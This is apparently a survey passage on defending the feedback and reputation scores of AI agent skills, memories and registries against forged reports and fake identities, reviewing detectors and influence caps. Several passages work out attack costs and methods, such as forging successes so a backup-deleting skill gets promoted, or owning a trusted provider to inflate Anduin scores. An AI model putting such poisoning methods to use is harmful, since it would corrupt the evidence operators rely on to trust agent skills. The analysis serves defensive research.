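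On a synthetic test of conflicting claims, the full system chose the wrong claim over an available right one in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 23.3% for a rule that always keeps the latest claim. The error rate was lower partly because the system left more conflicts open, deciding 58% of cases while the latest-claim rule decided 97%. With every author's trust fixed at 0.5, the system decided only 33% of cases and made this mistake in 15.5% of them, so the trust records were useful. Jlassi and colleagues did not test the Wilson bound separately.

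*AECG* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) uses a different cautious score for teams of agents. It estimates a memory's reliability as a probability distribution, then subtracts one standard deviation from the mean. The memory can become a skill if this score beats the average of comparable memories by more than 0.05. One standard deviation is a fairly mild penalty. A memory with a single success and a perfect recent average scores 0.43, about twice its Wilson bound. It would qualify if comparable memories averaged less than 0.38, so the threshold is lower when those memories are weak. An attacker could also lower it by reporting false failures for them.

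By design, successes count toward the score automatically, but a failure counts only if two language model judges independently blame the same skill and are confident enough. This protects good skills from unfair blame but can also hide real failures. If the judges agreed on only a quarter of the backup skill's failures, its record would show 12 successes and 2 failures, a success rate of 0.86. Tian and colleagues partly compensate by giving each counted failure extra weight in the promotion score.

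Their better-supported idea is to track recent results separately from the full history. They took four reliable skills and secretly broke a step or condition in each. When the system tracked both records, it sent a broken skill for review after 3.8 uses on average, compared with 9.7 when it tracked only the full history. With the full history alone, a long record of success, real or forged, takes many failures to overturn.

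*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on removing bad skills. Its system calculates (successes − failures) / trials for each skill and retires the skill if the result is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials, which is equivalent to a success rate of 45% or less. The library holds at most 50 active skills.

They also give a proof that the library can't make the agent much worse. Average performance should stay above

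performance without skills − (τ + ε) − Cδ

where *τ* is the retirement threshold (0.10), *ε* is the allowance for estimation error (0.20), *C* is the maximum number of skills (50) and *δ* is the chance that any one estimate is further off than that (0.001). The total margin is 0.35. On their main test, a set of hard programming problems, the agent solved 25.8% without skills, so the guarantee is that it will solve at least −9%. On a second test, where the agent started at 65%, the floor is 30%.

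The proof also assumes that the score measures a skill's gain over having no skill, but it measures only whether the skill succeeds more often than it fails. A skill that raised the success rate on hard problems from 26% to 40% would score −0.20 and could be retired, while one that lowered the rate on easy problems from 90% to 60% would score +0.20 and stay. A new skill can also do harm for 99 trials before the rule applies.

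In practice the library worked well. Over 100 rounds, the success rate on held-out problems rose by 33 percentage points, compared with almost no change without skills. Zhang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 32.8 |
| No skills | 0.2 |
| Top search result used without asking the model whether it fits | 7.7 |
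| No guidance on how to write skills | 18.7 |
| Retirement after 20 trials at a threshold of 0 | −1.9 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | 37.4 |
| Maximum of 100 skills instead of 50 | 31.7 |

Stricter retirement eliminated the entire gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unlucky early results, since 20 trials are too few to judge a skill. Comparing a skill's successes with its failures, instead of with the success rate without the skill, could explain the loss equally well. A skill that raised the success rate on these problems from 26% to 50% would help greatly, yet it would have no more successes than failures in 59% of 20-trial records. The test changed both the number of trials and the threshold, so it can't separate the two explanations. The larger library made little difference on average, although its results varied more between runs.

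To measure what a skill adds, the system has to run the same task with and without it. *UpliftMem* (2026) defines a memory's value as the expected difference in the same agent's results with and without that memory. In one example, an agent with no memory correctly chose a $49 waterproof backpack for a buyer with a $60 limit, but bought an $89 one after reading a stored recommendation. These comparisons need extra runs, so *UpliftMem* limits their number and chooses those most likely to change what the agent retrieves. They also make false praise harder to exploit, because forging a success for the run with the skill doesn't change how the agent performs without it. An attacker who can corrupt the results of both runs can still fake a difference between them.

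## Can coordinated fake raters be detected?

Forged reports raise a confidence bound just as honest ones do, so an operator may try to identify the accounts that sent them and discard all reports from those accounts. Researchers have built detectors for fake raters on shopping sites, app stores and social networks. These detectors catch many careless fraudsters but miss attackers who behave like ordinary users, and they sometimes flag honest people who work together or use the same tools.

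### Signals of coordination

The simplest signal is a skewed set of ratings. Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation*, look for reviewers who disagree with the majority unusually often. A rating disagrees if it falls on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the product's average. If a share φ of all ratings disagree, the probability that a reviewer with *n* ratings disagrees *k* or more times by chance is

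P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) φ^i (1 − φ)^(n−i)

where the sum runs over *i* from *k* to *n*. If φ is 10%, an honest reviewer has about a 1 in 600 chance of disagreeing in at least five of ten ratings.

The method needs honest reviewers to outnumber fake ones, or the honest ones become the dissenters. Savage and colleagues accept this assumption and give frequent dissenters less weight when they recalculate each average. But the method can fail even with an honest majority. Twelve of the backup skill's 20 honest reports are successes, so a forged success agrees with the majority, and the people who honestly reported the eight failures look like spammers.

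*FairPlay* (2017) searches Google Play for groups of accounts that reviewed many of the same apps and posted their reviews of a particular app around the same time.

In *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (2012), Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues searched Amazon ratings for groups of reviewers who had all rated the same products, then compared the reviewers' scores and timing. They required at least three shared products because two honest people can easily rate the same two. They warn that existing methods usually fail when colluders greatly outnumber honest raters, or when they rate normally most of the time and target only a few products.

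Allahbakhsh and colleagues also deleted everyone with fewer than ten ratings, arguing that such people can't threaten the system. That may be true of Amazon, but three false records were enough to change a skill in SkillClaw.

One person may also control several accounts. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) uses the apps that accounts have reviewed to split an app's reviewers into tightly connected groups, each of which may belong to a different paid worker. Payment details, devices or funding sources can give more direct evidence of who controls an account.

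### BIRDNEST

*BIRDNEST* (Hooi, Shah and colleagues, 2015) looks for users whose ratings and timing are both unusual. It gives an example with three users. Alice has given four ratings and Bob has given 50, all of them five stars. Carol has given about 300, in a typical mixture. Bob is the most suspicious, because Alice may simply have liked her first four purchases.

The method works in four steps:

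1. Sort users into clusters with similar ratings and similar gaps between ratings, allowing each person to differ somewhat from the rest of the cluster.
2. Use each user's record to estimate the range of long-term habits that could plausibly have produced it. Alice's range is wide and Bob's is narrow.
3. Calculate how rare those habits are among all users, averaged over the plausible range.
4. Do this separately for ratings and timing, then add the results.

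In symbols, the score for ratings is

s = −E[log F(p)]

where *p* is a plausible set of long-term habits, *F(p)* measures how common those habits are, and *E* is the average over the range from step 2. The score for timing has the same form. BIRDNEST divides each by its standard deviation before adding them, so that neither dominates.

Hooi and colleagues tested BIRDNEST on 3.3 million ratings by 1.1 million Flipkart users. A real user resembling Bob ranked about 800th for suspicion, one resembling Carol about 10,000th and one resembling Alice about 189,000th. Flipkart's investigators examined the 250 most suspicious users and found that 211 were involved in fraud, including all of the top 50. Most of the fraudsters gave four or five stars to several products from one seller, or gave one or two stars to another seller's products.

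The 50 accounts that BIRDNEST ranked as most suspicious were all fraudulent, but the investigators checked only accounts it had flagged, so their results don't show how much fraud it missed. If 1% of Flipkart's users were fraudulent, there would be 11,000 of them, and the 211 would be less than 2% of the total. If there were only 300, the 211 would be 70%. Checking a random sample of the other accounts would have helped to distinguish these cases.

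Precision was also lower further down the list. Of the 200 users ranked 51st to 250th, 161 (80.5%) were fraudulent. An operator who wants to catch more fraud therefore has to accept more false accusations.

BIRDNEST has no special defence against *camouflage*, the mixing of fraudulent ratings with ordinary ones. It relies on a fraudster's ratings or timing differing from most people's. An attacker can avoid standing out by spacing out reports and including some failures, or by using each account only once, since an account with one rating resembles Alice.

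### FairJudge

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *FairJudge*, also consider whether a person's ratings match what trustworthy people think of the same products. They put ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and define three quantities in terms of each other:

- A user's fairness, *F*, is the average reliability of that user's ratings.
- A rating's reliability, *R*, is ½(F + 1 − |rating − G|/2).
- A product's goodness, *G*, is the sum of R × rating over all its ratings, divided by the number of ratings.

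The algorithm starts every score at 1 and recalculates the scores until they stop changing. In one small example, five users agree about three products and a sixth always disagrees. The five end with a fairness of 0.86 and the sixth with 0.22. The full version also moves users with few ratings towards a fairness of 0.5 and uses BIRDNEST's timing score.

Flipkart's investigators confirmed fraud by 80 of the 100 users FairJudge ranked least fair. Kumar and colleagues also compared several detectors on five sites, measuring how well each ranked known unfair users ahead of known fair ones. With neither BIRDNEST nor FairJudge trained on labelled examples, BIRDNEST scored 85.7 out of 100 on Flipkart but 19.1 on Amazon, while FairJudge scored 57.1 and 56.2.

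Differences in labelling may explain part of BIRDNEST's drop. Fraud investigators labelled the Flipkart users, whereas Amazon users counted as unfair if fewer than a quarter of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". That is a poor test of fraud. Still, a detector that works on one shopping site may do badly on another, and agent feedback differs from the reviews on both sites.

FairJudge accounts for camouflage, where an account mixes honest and false ratings, by giving each rating its own reliability. But an account's honest ratings still raise the reliability of its false ones. Suppose an account agrees completely with the consensus on nine skills and contradicts it completely on a tenth. Without the adjustments for timing and short records, its fairness settles at 0.90 and the false rating has a reliability of 0.45. The same rating from an account that always lies would have a reliability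 of zero.

Accounts with only one rating are a bigger problem. Suppose 20 forged successes bring the backup skill to 32 successes and 8 failures, each from a different account. Without those adjustments, each account's fairness is the share of accounts that agree with it, so those that reported success get 0.80 and those that reported failure get 0.20. The skill's goodness is the plain average of its ratings. The algorithm has no other ratings from these accounts to compare, so it can't correct the score and treats the honest complainants as unfair.

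### FRAUDAR and camouflage

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector for attackers who know how it works and use camouflage. It looks for a group of accounts and products with unusually many ratings between them. The density of a group *S* is

g(S) = total weight of the ratings inside S / number of accounts and products in S

Each rating has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where *d* is the number of ratings the product has received. This gives less weight to ratings of popular products, which many people rate anyway. The algorithm starts with every account and product, repeatedly removes whichever contributes least, and returns the densest group it found along the way. That group always has at least half the highest possible density.

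Fake accounts can't lower the density of a fraudulent group through camouflage, which means rating honest products as well. Those ratings fall outside the group and don't change the popularity of the products inside it, so the weights and the density stay the same. If the weights depended on how active each account was, attackers could reduce them by rating more products.

Hooi and colleagues also calculated how much fraud could go undetected, assuming that at least half of each target's ratings are fraudulent. On TripAdvisor data, a group of 50 fake accounts rating 100 to 1,000 products could avoid detection only if it made fewer than 2% of the possible ratings. With 100 products, that allows almost 100 fake ratings, or about two per account.

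They then ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users. It found a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts with 68% of the possible links between them. The researchers mixed random samples of these accounts with control accounts and judged them without knowing which were which. They marked 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of control accounts with similar follower counts. The controls provide a baseline that a list of confirmed suspects would lack, but the study doesn't show how much fraud FRAUDAR missed.

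FRAUDAR did less well in later tests by researchers with rival methods. *BadLink* (2018) reports that it had a precision of 0.82 in one test with random camouflage, and that it failed when camouflage made the fake accounts about as densely connected as real ones. Both results are compatible with the proof, which guarantees that the fraudulent group's density won't fall but not that the algorithm will return exactly that group. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) found that FRAUDAR resisted camouflage but missed groups with far more accounts than products or the reverse.

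An attack on one skill forms the most unbalanced kind of group, with many accounts and only one skill. If all ratings had equal weight, density would be the number of ratings divided by the total number of accounts and skills. Twenty fake accounts that each rated the same skill once would have a density of 20/21, or 0.95. Ten honest colleagues who had each rated the same ten skills would have a density of 100/20, or 5, so FRAUDAR would score the colleagues as more suspicious.

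### Honest groups that look coordinated

Similar false alarms make it hard to detect collusion in peer review. At computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and some groups bid for each other's papers to exchange favourable reviews. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) added artificial colluders to two sets of bids, one from a 2021 conference and one largely synthetic, and tried to find the colluders with several detectors, including FRAUDAR.

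Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best detector overlapped with the true group by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so a detector that named ten suspects would correctly identify about five. Colluders who escaped every detector still got themselves assigned to review up to 30% of the group's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. The detectors used only bids and authorship, and Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as how closely a paper matches a reviewer's own work.

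An accurate detector can also flag many honest accounts if fraud is rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 accounts that report on an agent are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fake accounts and 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 fake accounts and about 20 honest ones.

### A public registry of AI agents

The most direct evidence about fake ratings of AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Anyone can create an account, called a wallet, and pay a small transaction fee to rate an agent. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by rating from a new wallet.

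Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. The standard launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the other two a few days later. By 13 May, people had registered 173,473 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration that listed at least one service.

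To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced the wallet that first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged several reviewers as a coordinated group if their money came from the same wallet, directly or through a chain of other wallets. They excluded cases in which the first funder was a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
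| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score where some ratings remained | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
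| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Evidence of an interaction here means a proof of payment or a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that agents commonly accept there. They found that 93.8% of these reviewers had not, and that those who had not wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some may have used free services or paid in other ways, but nobody could confirm that from the registry.

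### Does shared funding mean fraud?

Some of the groups were clearly coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there. Of those 21,863 ratings, 73% gave the same score, 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then stopped making transactions. The operator funded the wallets through a smart contract, so the main funding rule would have missed this group.

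But shared funding can also link honest people. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send funds to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchange wallets or estimate how many honest reviewers the rule flags. A platform that sets up wallets for its users could link them in the same way. Platforms already register agents for many people. One registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate wallets.

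The payment records are another reason to doubt the rule. On Base, 770 ratings came with a declared proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%. It flagged the same share of ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declared proofs mean little because the registry doesn't verify them. But they also report that 669 of the 770 cited payment codes belonging to real transactions, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings did. Either the attackers made real payments, perhaps to themselves, or the rule flagged real customers.

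If flagged reviewers were mainly promoting agents, removing their ratings should lower scores. On Ethereum, the median fell by 11.0 points, and by 15.9 points among agents that offered a service. But scores rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base, where the flagged reviewers may have been attacking competitors or running automated checks. On Base, they rated empty registrations about as readily as working agents, which fits automated activity better than paid promotion.

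Inconsistent scales could also have affected these changes. Some reviewers on Base used 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", others rated agents out of 100, and some recorded revenue in dollars. A plain average combines all of these numbers. Shared funding is therefore good evidence that ratings may not be independent, but weaker evidence that they are dishonest or inflated.

### The cost of moving an average

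Whoever sent them, so few ratings determined most agents' scores that a forger needed very little money. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker adds *k* ratings at the maximum, v_max, to bring the mean up to a target τ. The new mean is

(nm + k × v_max) / (n + k) = τ

Multiplying out gives nm + k × v_max = nτ + kτ, and collecting the terms in *k* gives

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)

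rounded up to a whole number. An agent with ratings of 70, 80, 90 and 100 has a mean of 85. To reach 90, it needs 4 × (90 − 85) / (100 − 90) = 2 more ratings of 100. For the backup skill, with success worth 1 and failure 0, the formula gives 20 × (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.80) = 20 false successes, as before.

On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed one maximum rating to reach 90, so the median cost was one transaction fee. On Base, agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating.

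An attacker can do more with one rating in practice, because the registry accepts numbers far outside the range of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each rating to a fixed range and using the median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme values. A single extreme rating barely moves the median, and an attacker needs about half of all ratings to control it completely. But when ratings have a maximum, the median can be easier to raise than the mean. If an agent has 100 honest ratings of 75, an attacker needs 150 fake ratings of 100 to raise its mean to 90, but only 101 to raise its median to 100.

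The median is also useless for a record of successes and failures. It is "success" for any record with more successes than failures, including the backup skill's 12 successes and 8 failures.

### Which signals work in a private outcome log?

Most companies keep their agents' outcome feedback in a private log and know more about each account than a blockchain researcher does. Most usefully, they can check whether an interaction took place and reject any report that doesn't match a logged run. Nearly all ERC-8004 ratings lacked evidence of an interaction.

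If the agent serves many customers, the operator can look for coordinated raters by checking which accounts share a billing account, a device or the administrator who created them. The operator can see these links directly instead of inferring them from money transfers. Within a single company, shared origin is much less informative because all employees have the same employer and often use the same network. Records of who created each account can still help expose a batch of fake accounts.

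Dense groups and skewed ratings are less useful for detecting fake raters of agent skills. Honest colleagues can form dense groups because they do the same work and use the same skills, and most people may report on too few skills to show whether their ratings are skewed. An attacker who uses each account once gives BIRDNEST and FairJudge almost no data to analyse. Kumar and colleagues got their most consistent results by training FairJudge on users already labelled as fair or unfair, but a new agent service is unlikely to have such labels.

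Automated feedback also makes detection harder. A hundred copies of one agent may send similar scores in similar words at similar times, and a detector could reasonably flag them as coordinated. The copies aren't fraudulent, but their reports aren't independent either. A detector that compares each rater with the rest would miss a generous self-grader if all the other graders were equally generous.

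False positives alone can make a skill in a private log look safer than it is. If a detector wrongly discarded five of the backup skill's eight honest failure reports, the record would become 12 successes in 15, or 0.80. The skill could then delete backups unattended, even though nobody had forged a report. Operators should therefore check flagged failure reports before discarding them, as with quarantined warnings.

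## Can the influence of fake identities be limited without detecting them?

An operator who can't reliably detect fake accounts can instead set an *influence cap*, a limit on how far one source or group of linked sources can move a score. The cap applies to everyone, so some honest feedback no longer counts, even when nobody is attacking.

### Why one vote per account fails

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two unfamiliar accounts belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, the only direct test is a task that one party couldn't do for both accounts at once, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

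- An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as 100 users. A harder puzzle would shut out the weakest user.
- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass them for one account after another, without limit.
- If a newcomer can join whenever *q* existing accounts vouch for it, an attacker who controls *q* accounts can vouch for any number of others.
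- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can get several accounts in. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can get 100.

Preventing the attack would require all parties to have nearly equal resources, the system to test every account at the same time, and each new account to need endorsements from more accounts than there are dishonest parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Where accounts are free, a rule of one vote per account therefore lets someone gain influence by creating more accounts.

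The result doesn't apply when an authority exists. A company that issues its employees' logins is such an authority, so fake identities are mainly a problem for agents that serve the public or many customers. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses, unrelated to the storage network, would have removed much of the network's protection against fake identities.

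### Scores that depend on who is asking

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, such as ratings or payments, and not on which accounts they are. Everyone who looks up an account then sees the same number.

An attacker can defeat a symmetric reputation score by creating one fake account for every account in the network and linking the fakes to each other in exactly the same pattern. The fake copy of the most trusted account then has the same position among the fakes as the original has among the real accounts. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of links, so it must give both accounts the same reputation, even though no honest user has ever dealt with the fake.

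The attack fails if the score starts from an account the user already trusts, because no link leads from that account to the copied network. One such score, *maximum flow*, treats each link as a pipe with limited capacity and measures how much could flow from the trusted account to the one being rated. Suppose that honest accounts have only two links to the attacker's accounts, each with a capacity of 10. Any flow to a fake account has to cross one of those links, so no fake account can score above 20, even if the attacker adds thousands of fakes with huge capacities between them.

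The two links form a *cut*, a set of links whose removal separates the starting point from the destination. Maximum flow cannot exceed the total capacity of any cut. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman proved resistance only for certain asymmetric scores, so a trusted starting point isn't enough without a suitable scoring formula.

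A personal starting point also has drawbacks, because two users may see different scores for the same skill and a new user with no links sees no scores.

### Influence that raters have to earn

The *influence limiter* gives raters more weight as their ratings prove useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe this algorithm, which they introduced in 2007 for sites that recommend films, books or articles. It works in four steps:

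1. Each new rater gets a tiny allowance of influence, c/n.
2. When someone rates an item, the system moves its prediction for the target user only as far as that rater's allowance permits.
3. If the target user later rates the item, the system checks whether the earlier rating had moved the prediction closer to the truth or further away.
4. The system adds any improvement to the rater's allowance and subtracts any damage.

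Under this rule, the harm a rater does can never exceed the good they have already done by more than *c/n*, so an attacker with *n* fake accounts can do at most *c* of net damage, whatever share of the raters is honest. Raters can gain influence only by making the predictions more accurate, so the rule doesn't reward strategic lying.

Limiting influence this way makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers report. The total information it discards from each honest rater grows with log(n/c). If, for example, every good rating doubles a rater's allowance and *c* is 1, a newcomer needs about ten good ratings to reach full influence when the system must withstand 1,000 fake accounts, and about 20 when it must withstand a million.

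Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method can avoid an information loss of this order, because lucky guessers look like experts. If 1,000 fake accounts guess "success" or "failure" at random on evenly balanced items, about one will get ten in a row right. Among a million, about one will get 20 in a row right. A system can't trust anyone until their record is longer than the luckiest fake account's is likely to be. With unlimited fake accounts, it could never trust anyone, so it would have to discard all the information from honest raters.

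An agent's operator could use the same rule, with a trial restore or the operator's own review in place of the target user's later rating. Whatever replaces that rating has to be trustworthy. If it is another public report, the attacker's accounts can confirm each other and gain influence together.

The guarantee also limits total prediction error without considering how much harm each error does. An attacker could report accurately on 50 harmless formatting skills to build up a large allowance, then use it to submit false reports on the skill that deletes backups. The total error would stay within the limit, but the damage might still be serious. Keeping a separate allowance for high-risk skills would prevent this, although honest raters would then have to build up both allowances. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that the algorithm also counts only a rating's immediate effect, not how it may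 distort later predictions.

### Votes limited by links

SumUp, a vote-counting system from 2009, limits fake votes by using a network of trust links between people, so it doesn't need raters to have a record. One trusted account collects the votes. It assigns a capacity to each link and counts only the votes that can reach it within those capacities. Links far from the collector usually carry one vote each, so an attacker with 1,000 fake accounts but only three links to honest users can get about three votes counted. SumUp also reduces the voting power of attackers who repeatedly vote dishonestly.

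The same rule limits honest groups on the edge of the network. If 50 colleagues connect to everyone else through two links, only about two of their votes count. SumUp doesn't detect fake identities, so it can't distinguish these colleagues from 50 fakes behind two links. Its protection also depends on trust links being hard to get. If people accept requests from strangers, the attacker gains about one vote with each accepted request.

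### Anduin: payments as links

Software agents have no friendships to link them, so *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a reputation score from their payments for services. The researchers collected data on 66.1 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

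When a buyer needs a new provider, Anduin scores the options in five steps:

1. It lists the buyer's *known providers*, those the buyer has already paid.
2. It finds other customers of those providers.
3. It lists the providers that these customers have paid and the buyer hasn't. These are the candidates.
4. It draws every route from the buyer to a known provider, then to another customer, then to a candidate. The capacity of each step is the amount paid over the past 90 days.
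5. It scores each candidate by the maximum flow from the buyer.

Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. The two customers' payments would allow a score of 9, but every path from the buyer to the candidate goes through the buyer's own $4 payment, so the candidate scores 4.

Two cuts limit how high an attacker's candidate can score. One consists of the buyer's own payments, which nobody else can forge, so no candidate can score more than the buyer has spent. The other consists of the payments that the attacker's accounts make to known providers. An attacker can move money between its own accounts for little more than transaction fees, but it can't recover money paid to an honest provider. If the fake accounts have paid known providers *m* dollars in total, the attacker's candidate can't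 score more than *m*, regardless of how many accounts share the payments. Post, Shah and Mislove used maximum flow in a similar way in Bazaar, an earlier system for online marketplaces.

The strict score ranked candidates poorly because many of them reached the limit set by the buyer's own spending and tied. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions.

The summed version scores each of the other customers separately and adds the results, so they no longer compete for the same $4. It first measures how much spending the buyer *b* and another customer *b′* have in common:

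bridge(b, b′) = Σ min(w(b, p), w(b′, p))

Here *w* is the amount paid and the sum runs over the known providers *p*. The score for a candidate *p′* is then

Σ min(bridge(b, b′), w(b′, p′))

where the sum runs over the other customers. In the example, the larger customer contributes 4 and the smaller one contributes 1, so the score is 5.

The amplified version multiplies the buyer's payment to each known provider by the number of that provider's other customers who also paid the candidate. The $4 becomes $8, which the customers can share unevenly, and the score is 8. Both looser versions remove the limit set by the buyer's spending but keep the limit of *m*.

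### What manipulation cost

Ramji and colleagues tested the scores on 813 buyers who had paid a new provider within 30 days of a cutoff date. They checked how often each score ranked that provider first. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank a fake provider first for all 813 buyers. Together, those buyers had spent $41,331.

| Score | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Share of buyers' spending | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
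|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $310 |
| Total spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | about 0% | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Summed version | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
| Amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

The amplified version was almost as accurate as *collaborative filtering*, the standard method of recommending what similar customers chose, and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. It probably cost more to manipulate than the strict score because it also gives honest providers higher scores, which the attacker has to beat. The strict score's tighter guarantee made it less accurate, and it ranked the right provider first for fewer than one buyer in 20.

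The 20% figure is an average, and some targets are much cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Under collaborative filtering it would have cost $1.86. The advantage over collaborative filtering also shrinks when an attacker only needs a place in the top 25, where attacking the amplified version costs only 11 times as much.

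The test is weak evidence about quality because it measured whether a score predicted which service buyers chose next, and that service may not have been good. The 813 buyers were also fewer than 1% of the 136,646 in the 90-day data, because most buyers made no further payments in the following month. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider, instead of the dollars paid, raised the amplified version's accuracy to 25.5%. That would force an attacker to spend time as well as money, but Ramji and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the delay.

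### If a known provider is dishonest

Anduin's proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker can become a known provider by selling the buyer something cheap and genuine.

Suppose the buyer in the example paid its $4 to a provider the attacker secretly owns. The attacker creates 1,000 fake customers. Each pays $4 to that provider and $4 to the attacker's new candidate, and all the money comes back to the attacker. At the average fee of 1.7 cents, the 2,000 payments cost $34 in fees. Under the strict score, the candidate gets 4, because the buyer's payment limits the flow. Under the summed and amplified versions, it gets 4,000, and more fake customers would raise it further.

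The amplified score, which performs best, therefore fails badly when the assumption is wrong, while the strict score limits the damage to what the buyer paid the dishonest provider. An operator could use the amplified score to rank candidates and the strict score to cap spending on each one.

The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's candidate, because such a payment would reflect genuine service. But a provider could serve customers well for two months and then stop delivering. The payments it had already received would keep supporting its score until they left the 90-day window, at no cost to the attacker. The cost estimates count payments to known providers as pure losses, although the attacker gets the services and may be able to use them.

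### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses cuts to limit what buyers can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if paths of unused trust from buyer to seller can carry its full value. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases it and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. Neutral feedback only releases it, and bad feedback destroys it along the whole path.

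At any moment, the most that honest agents can lose to dishonest ones is the total trust on the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities behind those links, and the amount at risk did not change. Under two simpler rules, based on the number or value of positive reports, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold. Because they had set the simpler rules so that each identity added the same amount of risk, the experiment confirms the proof but doesn't estimate real losses.

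The system also limits how much trust between honest agents false complaints can destroy. A dishonest buyer has to pay honest sellers before it can route payments through them. If paths can have at most ten links, each dollar it pays lets it destroy at most $9 of that trust.

The system's safeguards blocked many payments. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, the system accepted only 50% of sample payments at its most permissive settings. Another 6% failed because of limits on the number and length of paths, and the remaining 44% were larger than the network's trust links could carry by any route. On a synthetic network with 8,192 agents and six outgoing links per agent, the system accepted every sample payment. The safeguards would therefore block a much larger share of payments in a young market than in a well-connected one. Approving even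 a simple payment also costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is more than the typical x402 payment.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the limit applies to losses at any single moment, not to losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a failure before the feedback deadline, the system treats the silence as neutral and releases the trust, so the same seller can cheat again. The backup skill has this problem because its damage may appear weeks after the run.

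### A global ranking with a weaker limit

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which gives every agent one public rank based on how often other agents call it and how well it performs. It works like PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them. They prove that a group of fake agents can't capture more than this share of the usage score:

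α + (1 − α)v

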